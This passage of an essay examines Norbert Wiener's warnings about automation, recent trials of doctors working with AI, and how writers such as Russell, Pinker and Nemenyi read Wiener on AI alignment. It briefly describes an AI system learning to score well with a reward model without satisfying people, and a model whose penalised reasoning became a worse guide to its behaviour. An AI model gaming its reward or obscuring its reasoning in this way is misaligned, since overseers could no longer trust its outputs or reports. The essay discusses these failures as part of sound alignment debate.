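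Wiener also assumed that shifting responsibility to a machine works, at least on the conscience of the person who does it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found evidence against this in four experiments with 1,801 people. They described a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake over loans, without saying which member was at fault. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. This held even when participants imagined being that human. They apparently thought the AI had little freedom to act otherwise, and so held the human more responsible.

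*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment about a legal decision that points the other way. Ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's part in the decision grew. But the scenarios with more AI also gave the human less authority, so participants had good reason to blame him less. Both experiments used imaginary cases, and their results are compatible, since a person can pass some of the blame to a machine after really giving up the decision, but cannot easily do so when merely working beside it.

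A person can lose moral responsibility without being a coward or wanting to give it up. *Don't blame me* (2026) concludes that engineers can make a system safer by restricting the choices of the person who oversees it, but that doing so risks weakening that person's moral responsibility.

### Why automation needs more thought

Gadget worshippers expect machines to take over our difficult thinking. Wiener calls this "palpably false". A goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals unless someone designs it to. A person who acts for himself can begin with a rough plan and deal with difficulties as they arise, but the designer of an automatic process has to foresee them. The designer's errors of foresight will therefore do more harm, increasingly so as automation spreads.

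In the 1960s many people hoped to avoid such errors, especially in the control of nuclear weapons, with fail-safe devices, which make a breakdown harmless rather than prevent it. For example, a failing pump should empty itself of water rather than explode under pressure. Wiener considers these devices useful when engineers understand the particular danger, as the pump's designer must know that pressure can burst it. They are of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised. Wiener was thinking of slow dangers to the whole human race, which only a careful study of society would reveal in time. He accepts that fail-safe devices may be necessary but does not think they are sufficient.

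Wiener concludes that as engineers become better at achieving human purposes, they must become more accustomed "to formulate human purposes". People used to get by with a poor understanding of what they wanted because they lacked the power to do much about it. When hunger was the great threat, growing more food was safe. Wiener compares hunger with gravity, a constant pull in one direction that our muscles are used to. Without that pull, a traveller in a spacecraft needs handles to hold on to.

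His best example comes from a dinner with a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, who talked about curing old age. He found the prospect terrifying, above all for the doctors. He thought humanity could not survive if every life were prolonged indefinitely, so almost every death would become somebody's decision, and patients might come to see each doctor as their "ultimate executioner". Doctors have never had to agree on how long people should live, because they could not do much about it.

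Taken literally, the demand that designers foresee every step would rule out learning machines, because their makers choose a criterion of success and let the machines learn the steps through practice. The demand is also hard to reconcile with Wiener's own wish for a handle in the self-steering car to deal with what the designer failed to foresee. It makes more sense for machines that no one can correct along the way. Wiener also knew that not every automatic device needs more thought than it saves. In his interview with U.S. News & World Report, published on 24 February 1964, less than a month before his death, he recommended computers for bookkeeping and selling tickets.

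Wiener was less kind to computer owners. When an interviewer asked whether people were using computers intelligently, he answered "In 10 per cent of the cases, yes", a figure that must have been a guess. He said that many bought a machine to get "intelligence that isn't there". Asked about unintelligent uses of automation, he said there most definitely were some, but that examples were not his field.

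In the book, the gadget worshipper craves power and perhaps wants to escape blame. In the interview, he expects the machine to do everything while people "sit down and take it easy", which is a much more ordinary and far more common fault. Wiener told the magazine that a machine may give you what you ask for but "won't tell you what to ask for". He did not object to advice from machines. On nuclear weapons, he wanted systems that would work out the consequences of pushing the button in many different circumstances and tell us when not to push it.

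### The human critic

In chapter VI, Wiener adapts the Gospel to state his remedy, which is to "Render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer what belongs to the computer. The computer is faster and more uniform, but the brain can work with vague ideas, such as those in poems and paintings, which a computer of the 1960s could not have used. Wiener wanted engineers to study systems that combine people and computers. He belonged to a group that was working on an artificial hand. Electrical activity in the muscles of the stump would control the hand, and vibrators on the skin would provide a sense of touch.

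For learning machines, the division depends on the criterion of success, which is much less clear in translation than in checkers. A good translation gives its readers the same impression as the original gave to people who knew the language, and nobody can reduce that to rules. Wiener suggests a partial test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, another translates it back, and someone who knows English checks that the result is recognisably equivalent to the original. Passing this test is necessary for a good translation, but not sufficient.

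Wiener therefore wanted an expert translator to criticize the machine's work and teach it through exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine could offer many versions of each sentence and let the expert choose the best, instead of producing a complete translation itself. Wiener allowed that the machine might one day learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course, but the office would still need a linguist with trustworthy judgment.

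Wiener thought the argument applied "with equal or even greater force" to medical diagnosis. A machine could pick out signs for the doctor to use, but a permanent policy of letting it finish the diagnosis alone would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

People would also have to keep reconsidering their aims. In an article for a Moscow philosophy journal in 1961, Wiener had argued that every generation or so must reassess what science contributes to the stability of society. The journal printed it with a considerably longer reply from a strict Marxist. Wiener thought he would have met almost the same reception in an American journal, because both sides in the Cold War wanted to fix permanently the ideas of a period long past. He described his thesis as opposing rigidity, without taking a position for or against communism.

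### When the machine scores better than the critic

The psychologist Paul Meehl had already given a reason to doubt the human critic. In a 1954 book, he compared predictions that experts made by judgment with predictions from statistical rules. He reviewed twenty studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the rules consistently did better, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* records that by 1996 he had counted 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the experts.

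The advantage is usually small. One review cited in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* put it at 0.12 of a standard deviation. The studies also cover fields as different as finance and education, and *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* warns that it is difficult to know how to apply them to clinical practice. But even a small advantage is a problem for Wiener's argument, because a critic who judges less well than the machine will, on average, make its results worse when he overrules it. Wiener predicted that machines diagnosing alone would cause deaths, but he did not ask how many deaths doctors would cause without the machines.

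Two recent trials measured what doctors add to an AI system. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases based on real patients, and other doctors graded their reasoning without knowing whose it was. Doctors who used only conventional resources scored 75%. With a version of GPT-4, they scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results, but 90% according to its abstract. The trial shows that the model helped the doctors, but the difference between the model and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the doctors improved on the model's performance.

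Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, studied treatment plans as well as diagnosis. In a trial they ran in April 2026 and added to the paper, 101 doctors wrote 606 plans for the kind of cases a general doctor would refer to a specialist. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the assisted doctors still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out the model's good recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's.

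This supports half of Wiener's remedy. The doctors knew useful things that the model had missed, so combining the two was worthwhile. But Wiener wanted the expert to censor and select what the machine offered, and these doctors selected badly. Wu and colleagues' trial suggests that a doctor might do more good by adding to the machine's list than by cutting it. The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in the 106 experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

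Wiener could reply that applying a criterion differs from choosing one. A statistical rule can predict who will offend again better than a parole board can, but it cannot determine how much risk to the public justifies keeping a man in prison. Wu and colleagues' paper shows the same division. Twenty-nine doctors decided what would count as a good plan by rating thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. An AI grader then applied their ratings, agreeing with doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another. The AI systems outscored the assisted doctors by a standard that other doctors had set. The researchers had told the raters to consider only medical harm and ignore cost, a choice about purposes that a poorer health service might make differently.

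The reply gives up much of chapter VI. It keeps people in charge of the criterion but lets the machine finish the diagnosis wherever it does so better, which Wiener said would kill patients. It also assumes that people who have stopped making diagnoses will still know enough to judge the criterion. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who worries that doctors will lose their skills and says that already "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, is less worried. He used to fear that young surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but he says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to.

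Chehade's surgeons could do without that skill because better technology now served the same purpose. The doctors who wrote the standard for Wu and colleagues needed to know what happens to patients who miss a test or take the wrong drug, and they had learned much of that by treating patients. If Wiener was right that each generation must reconsider its criteria, the next generation will need another way to learn what happens to those patients.

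## How later writers came to read Wiener as an early alignment thinker

The historian Steve Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's warnings. They typically answered that Wiener was a great mathematician but also an eccentric, and hard to take seriously on the subject of society, as the journalist Doug Hill recounts in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017). Some researchers now count Wiener among the first to describe AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. They rely mainly on one sentence from his 1960 article and have made little use of his writing on know-what or the gadget worshippers.

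### A critic of power

In his introduction to the 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Heims presented Wiener as someone who saw technology as "applied social and moral philosophy" and wanted to know who would benefit from a new machine. He named writers such as David Noble as Wiener's successors. Noble had documented how automation took skilled work away from machinists. Heims's own example of misuse was the Reagan government's spending on systems for commanding a long nuclear war. He covered both the 1960 article and *God and Golem, Inc.* in a single sentence.

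The philosopher Terrell Bynum credits Wiener with founding information ethics, the study of how information technology affects human values. In his early-2000s paper *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum works mostly from the 1954 edition and finds in it a fuller standard for judging purposes than the chapter on know-what provides. Wiener argued there that the human body, unlike an ant's, equips people for a life of learning and variety. He also stated principles of justice: people should be free to develop their possibilities in full, what is just between A and B should stay just if they change places, good will should extend to all humanity, and the state should compel people no more than it must.

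People also have a strong capacity for quarrelling, so Wiener still needs a reason to prefer some human capacities to others. But the principles give know-what some content, because they count against any purpose that requires people to live like ants.

Bynum also came close to the alignment problem, in a few lines near the end of a paper about other things. He quoted Wiener's warnings about decision machines and concluded that we seem to need something like a code of ethics to program into them, which a learning machine might then alter.

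### One sentence from 1960

A member of an online forum where people discussed AI risk set passages from the 1960 article beside later essays such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The passages included Wiener's examples of a war game won on points and a slave who cannot be both intelligent and obedient.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the article to a much larger public in *Human Compatible* (2019). He called it "prescient" but "little-known", and used it to criticise what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Control engineers similarly minimise a cost function, and statisticians a loss function. Russell identifies this objective with Wiener's "purpose put into the machine". He writes that if we give the wrong one to a machine more intelligent than we are, it will achieve the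 objective "and we lose".

In the same year, John Brockman edited *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays that took *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. But Russell took the title of his chapter, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from the 1960 article.

When Russell quotes Wiener's sentence in *Human Compatible*, he keeps the condition that we cannot interfere effectively with the machine but omits Wiener's reason, that its action is too fast and irrevocable. The shortened sentence reads more like a general truth about machines with objectives. Technology and Society had emphasised speed two years earlier. When American share averages fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes in May 2010, Hill thought of Wiener's driver, who reacts too late to avoid the wall. People later blamed the crash on computerised trading. Russell also writes that Samuel's program learned to play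 checkers "far better than its creator", although Samuel was soon beating it again.

The title of Brian Christian's 2020 book, *The Alignment Problem*, helped make the phrase familiar outside the field.

Writers in 2026 do not always trace the idea to Wiener. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares a badly specified AI to King Midas, who turned his loved ones to gold. It credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with applying the story to AI, in work from 2012 and 2014, and cites Russell on the alignment problem. Wiener had drawn the same lesson from fairy tales in 1949. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) instead honours Wiener for his understanding of feedback and nonlinear systems. It argues that the AI of the past decade is closer to his programme of the 1940s than to the 1956 Dartmouth College programme that founded the field of artificial intelligence.

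### Four questions in one warning

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes specification failures, in which people tell a system to do the wrong thing, from generalization failures, in which they specify the goal correctly but the system learns to pursue something else. Wiener worried about both, and also about whether people had chosen good ends and who would give the orders. He often moved between these questions without saying so.

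| Question | Where Wiener raises it | Who takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated goal match the intended one? | The monkey's paw, the bottle factory, the war game | Russell |
| Will a machine that learns keep to the goal? | The djinnee, the clever slave, the chess machine that drifts into another task | Bynum, briefly |
| Have people chosen good ends? | Know-what, the player-piano, the doctors who hoped to cure old age | Bynum, The Marginalian |
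| Who commands the machine? | The 1947 letter, the governing machine, the gadget worshipper | Heims |

Wiener is strongest on stated goals, where he has a mechanism and good examples. He is weaker on whether a learning machine will keep to its goal, because his main examples, the djinnee and the slave, have wills of their own. A machine can fail to generalize without having a will. Samuel's checkers program, for example, could have learned weights that exploited Samuel's particular weaknesses and then lost to a stranger, even though winning was the right criterion throughout.

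Solving one of these problems can make another worse. The gadget worshipper would welcome a machine that did exactly what he meant, and so would a government that wanted Dubarle's governing machine. Wiener's famous sentence obscures this difficulty because it refers to the purpose "which we really desire" without saying who "we" are. Russell at least notes that our objectives are in "all eight billion of us". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further. It defines alignment in terms of the economist's principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts on behalf of another, and argues that alignment is neither merely technical nor a matter of finding the correct values.

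Wiener sometimes had a good reason to treat the questions together. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he asks who would write the rules of victory for a nuclear war game. If such a war is pointless, generals lose their purpose and missile companies lose an ideal market, since each missile can be used only once. Both therefore have reasons to underestimate the damage. Wiener writes that many will ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive". Here the goal is badly stated because of who states it, so a better technique for stating goals would not help much.

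### A critic in place of a method

Wiener gives no general method for finding out what people want or putting it into a machine. He comes closest in *God and Golem, Inc.*, with the expert translator who chooses among a machine's attempts.

Developers now do something similar with language models. In a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people evaluate a system's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns what they seem to prefer. The system is then trained to score well with the reward model. Wiener's translator remains available to object to the next sentence, whereas the reward model is a fixed imitation of people's judgments until someone retrains it. A system can therefore learn to score well without satisfying the people themselves. Both methods also depend on the critics recognizing a good answer, which is a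 reasonable assumption for a Danish translation but much less so for the aims of a country.

Russell proposes to leave the machine uncertain about our objectives, so that it has a reason to ask before acting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine gives an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first, and the owner allows the action only when it is good for him, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it asks. A machine that was certain the action was good would expect 10 either way, so it would gain nothing by asking.

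But the owner may judge badly. If he gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*, which is less than 2 once he is wrong more than 40% of the time. The machine in this example therefore defers only while it estimates his error rate at below 40%, whereas Russell writes that uncertain machines will "necessarily defer to humans". Such a machine might not defer to the doctors whose choices made an AI system's treatment plans worse.

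In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) repeats the proposal, arguing that specifying objectives completely and correctly is too difficult. This answers Wiener better than it may seem, because Wiener demanded certainty about the purpose only where we cannot interfere, and Russell, who does not expect certainty, tries to build machines that let us interfere.

### Pinker's objection

In his *Possible Minds* chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker agrees that Wiener foresaw the alignment problem but doesn't think it is much of a problem. He calls the usual disaster stories "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI must also be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet misunderstand a simple request. Pinker says that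 interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

Language models have largely proved Pinker right about interpretation. Someone who asked one for help paying off a house would not need to add that his son should live. But Pinker undermines his argument in the same chapter when he says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". A machine could understand that the factory owner has no use for unsold bottles and still maximise bottles if its makers trained it to.

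Pinker needs to answer Russell's example about testing. Social media companies use algorithms to select posts that users are likely to click on. According to Russell, the algorithms learned to change the users, because people with extreme views click more predictably. He blames this for the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO, which is far more than he shows. Still, a company that tested such an algorithm by counting clicks would have found that it worked very well.

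Pinker's better argument comes from Wiener, who described a healthy society as a feedback system in which people's experience changes how others govern them. Pinker points out that such feedback has made a great deal of technology safer. Governments and engineers studied accident statistics, and death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the early twentieth century. He asks why the same societies would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world.

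Wiener had less faith in feedback than Pinker does. In *Cybernetics* he hoped that a better understanding of society might outweigh the concentration of power his work contributed to, but called this "a very slight hope", as Heims quotes him. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he complained that the rules of the economic game change every ten years or so, which makes long runs of social data hard to interpret. Engineers made cars safer by studying a very large number of crashes, but they could not study nuclear wars that way.

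The disagreement between Wiener and Pinker depends on whether a machine's mistakes will show up while they are still small. Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning, which is some evidence for Pinker, because the researchers found the fault in a small run, and some for Wiener, because the fault made the model's reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. Pinker wrote in 2019 that AI succeeded only where a task needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That is no longer true, so his case now depends less on the machines' weakness and mainly on the institutions.

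### The original doomer

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, places Wiener in a line running from Samuel Butler in the 1860s to Geoffrey Hinton and Yudkowsky today. It argues that experts repeatedly announce that machines will outgrow us, the press believes them, and everyone insists that this time is different. It draws on Wiener's 1960 article and his unpublished 1949 essay, in which he also predicted mass unemployment and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". It concludes that his prophecies "didn't come true".

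This criticism is fair about unemployment, which never reached the scale he feared in the decades after he wrote. It works less well against his warnings about purposes, which were conditional. Wiener argued against letting a learning machine decide when to start a nuclear war, and the fact that nobody has done so doesn't refute him. He ended his essay by writing that we could live well with the machines if we were humble, "or we can be arrogant and die". Because he presented this as a choice, "doomer" is not quite the right word for him.

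The newsletter has a stronger case against Wiener's admirers, who tend to praise his foresight without mentioning the forecasts that failed. A famous mathematician's worry in 1960 is no evidence that what he feared will happen, so the argument for taking alignment seriously has to rest on what machines do now.

### Labour and slavery

Outside alignment research, people still quote Wiener about jobs. Afifi-Sabet's TechRadar article *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener* (2026) features his remark that the automated machine is "the economic equivalent of slave labour". Wiener reasoned that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept a slave's terms. Bynum records that he also met union leaders, managers and policymakers to discuss rules that might limit the harm from automatic factories.

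In *Robot Makes Free* (*Radical Philosophy*, 2023), Daniel Nemenyi interprets all of Wiener's warnings in terms of labour. He argues that Wiener's concern was "never about an autonomous machine enslaving humans" but about people who use other people as machines. As part of his evidence, he cites a talk Wiener gave in May 1950 before a student performance of *R.U.R.*, the Karel Čapek play that introduced the word "robot". Wiener demonstrated Palomilla, a motorised buggy that could steer towards or away from his torch, and told the audience that an aeroplane factory run by robots would still need an expert to tell them what to do. Nemenyi points out that Wiener called such machines automatic and avoided calling them autonomous, because they move by themselves but somebody else chooses their ends.

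For Nemenyi, the gadget worshipper, who wants workers to be limbs controlled by his own brain, is therefore a central figure. This reading explains much of what Russell leaves out, including the title of *The Human Use of Human Beings* and its remark that a machine may have parts of flesh and blood. But "never" is too strong. In the same talk, Wiener said of machines that if we failed to understand man as man, "we shall become their slaves and not they ours". Nemenyi quotes this but dismisses it as a science-fiction flourish. By 1960 Wiener was also taking Butler's prophecy seriously.

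Nemenyi is still right that the alignment reading leaves out the workers. If engineers made the bottle factory's machines do exactly what the owner meant, he would stop making bottles in time to avoid bankruptcy, but the people the machines had replaced would still be out of work.
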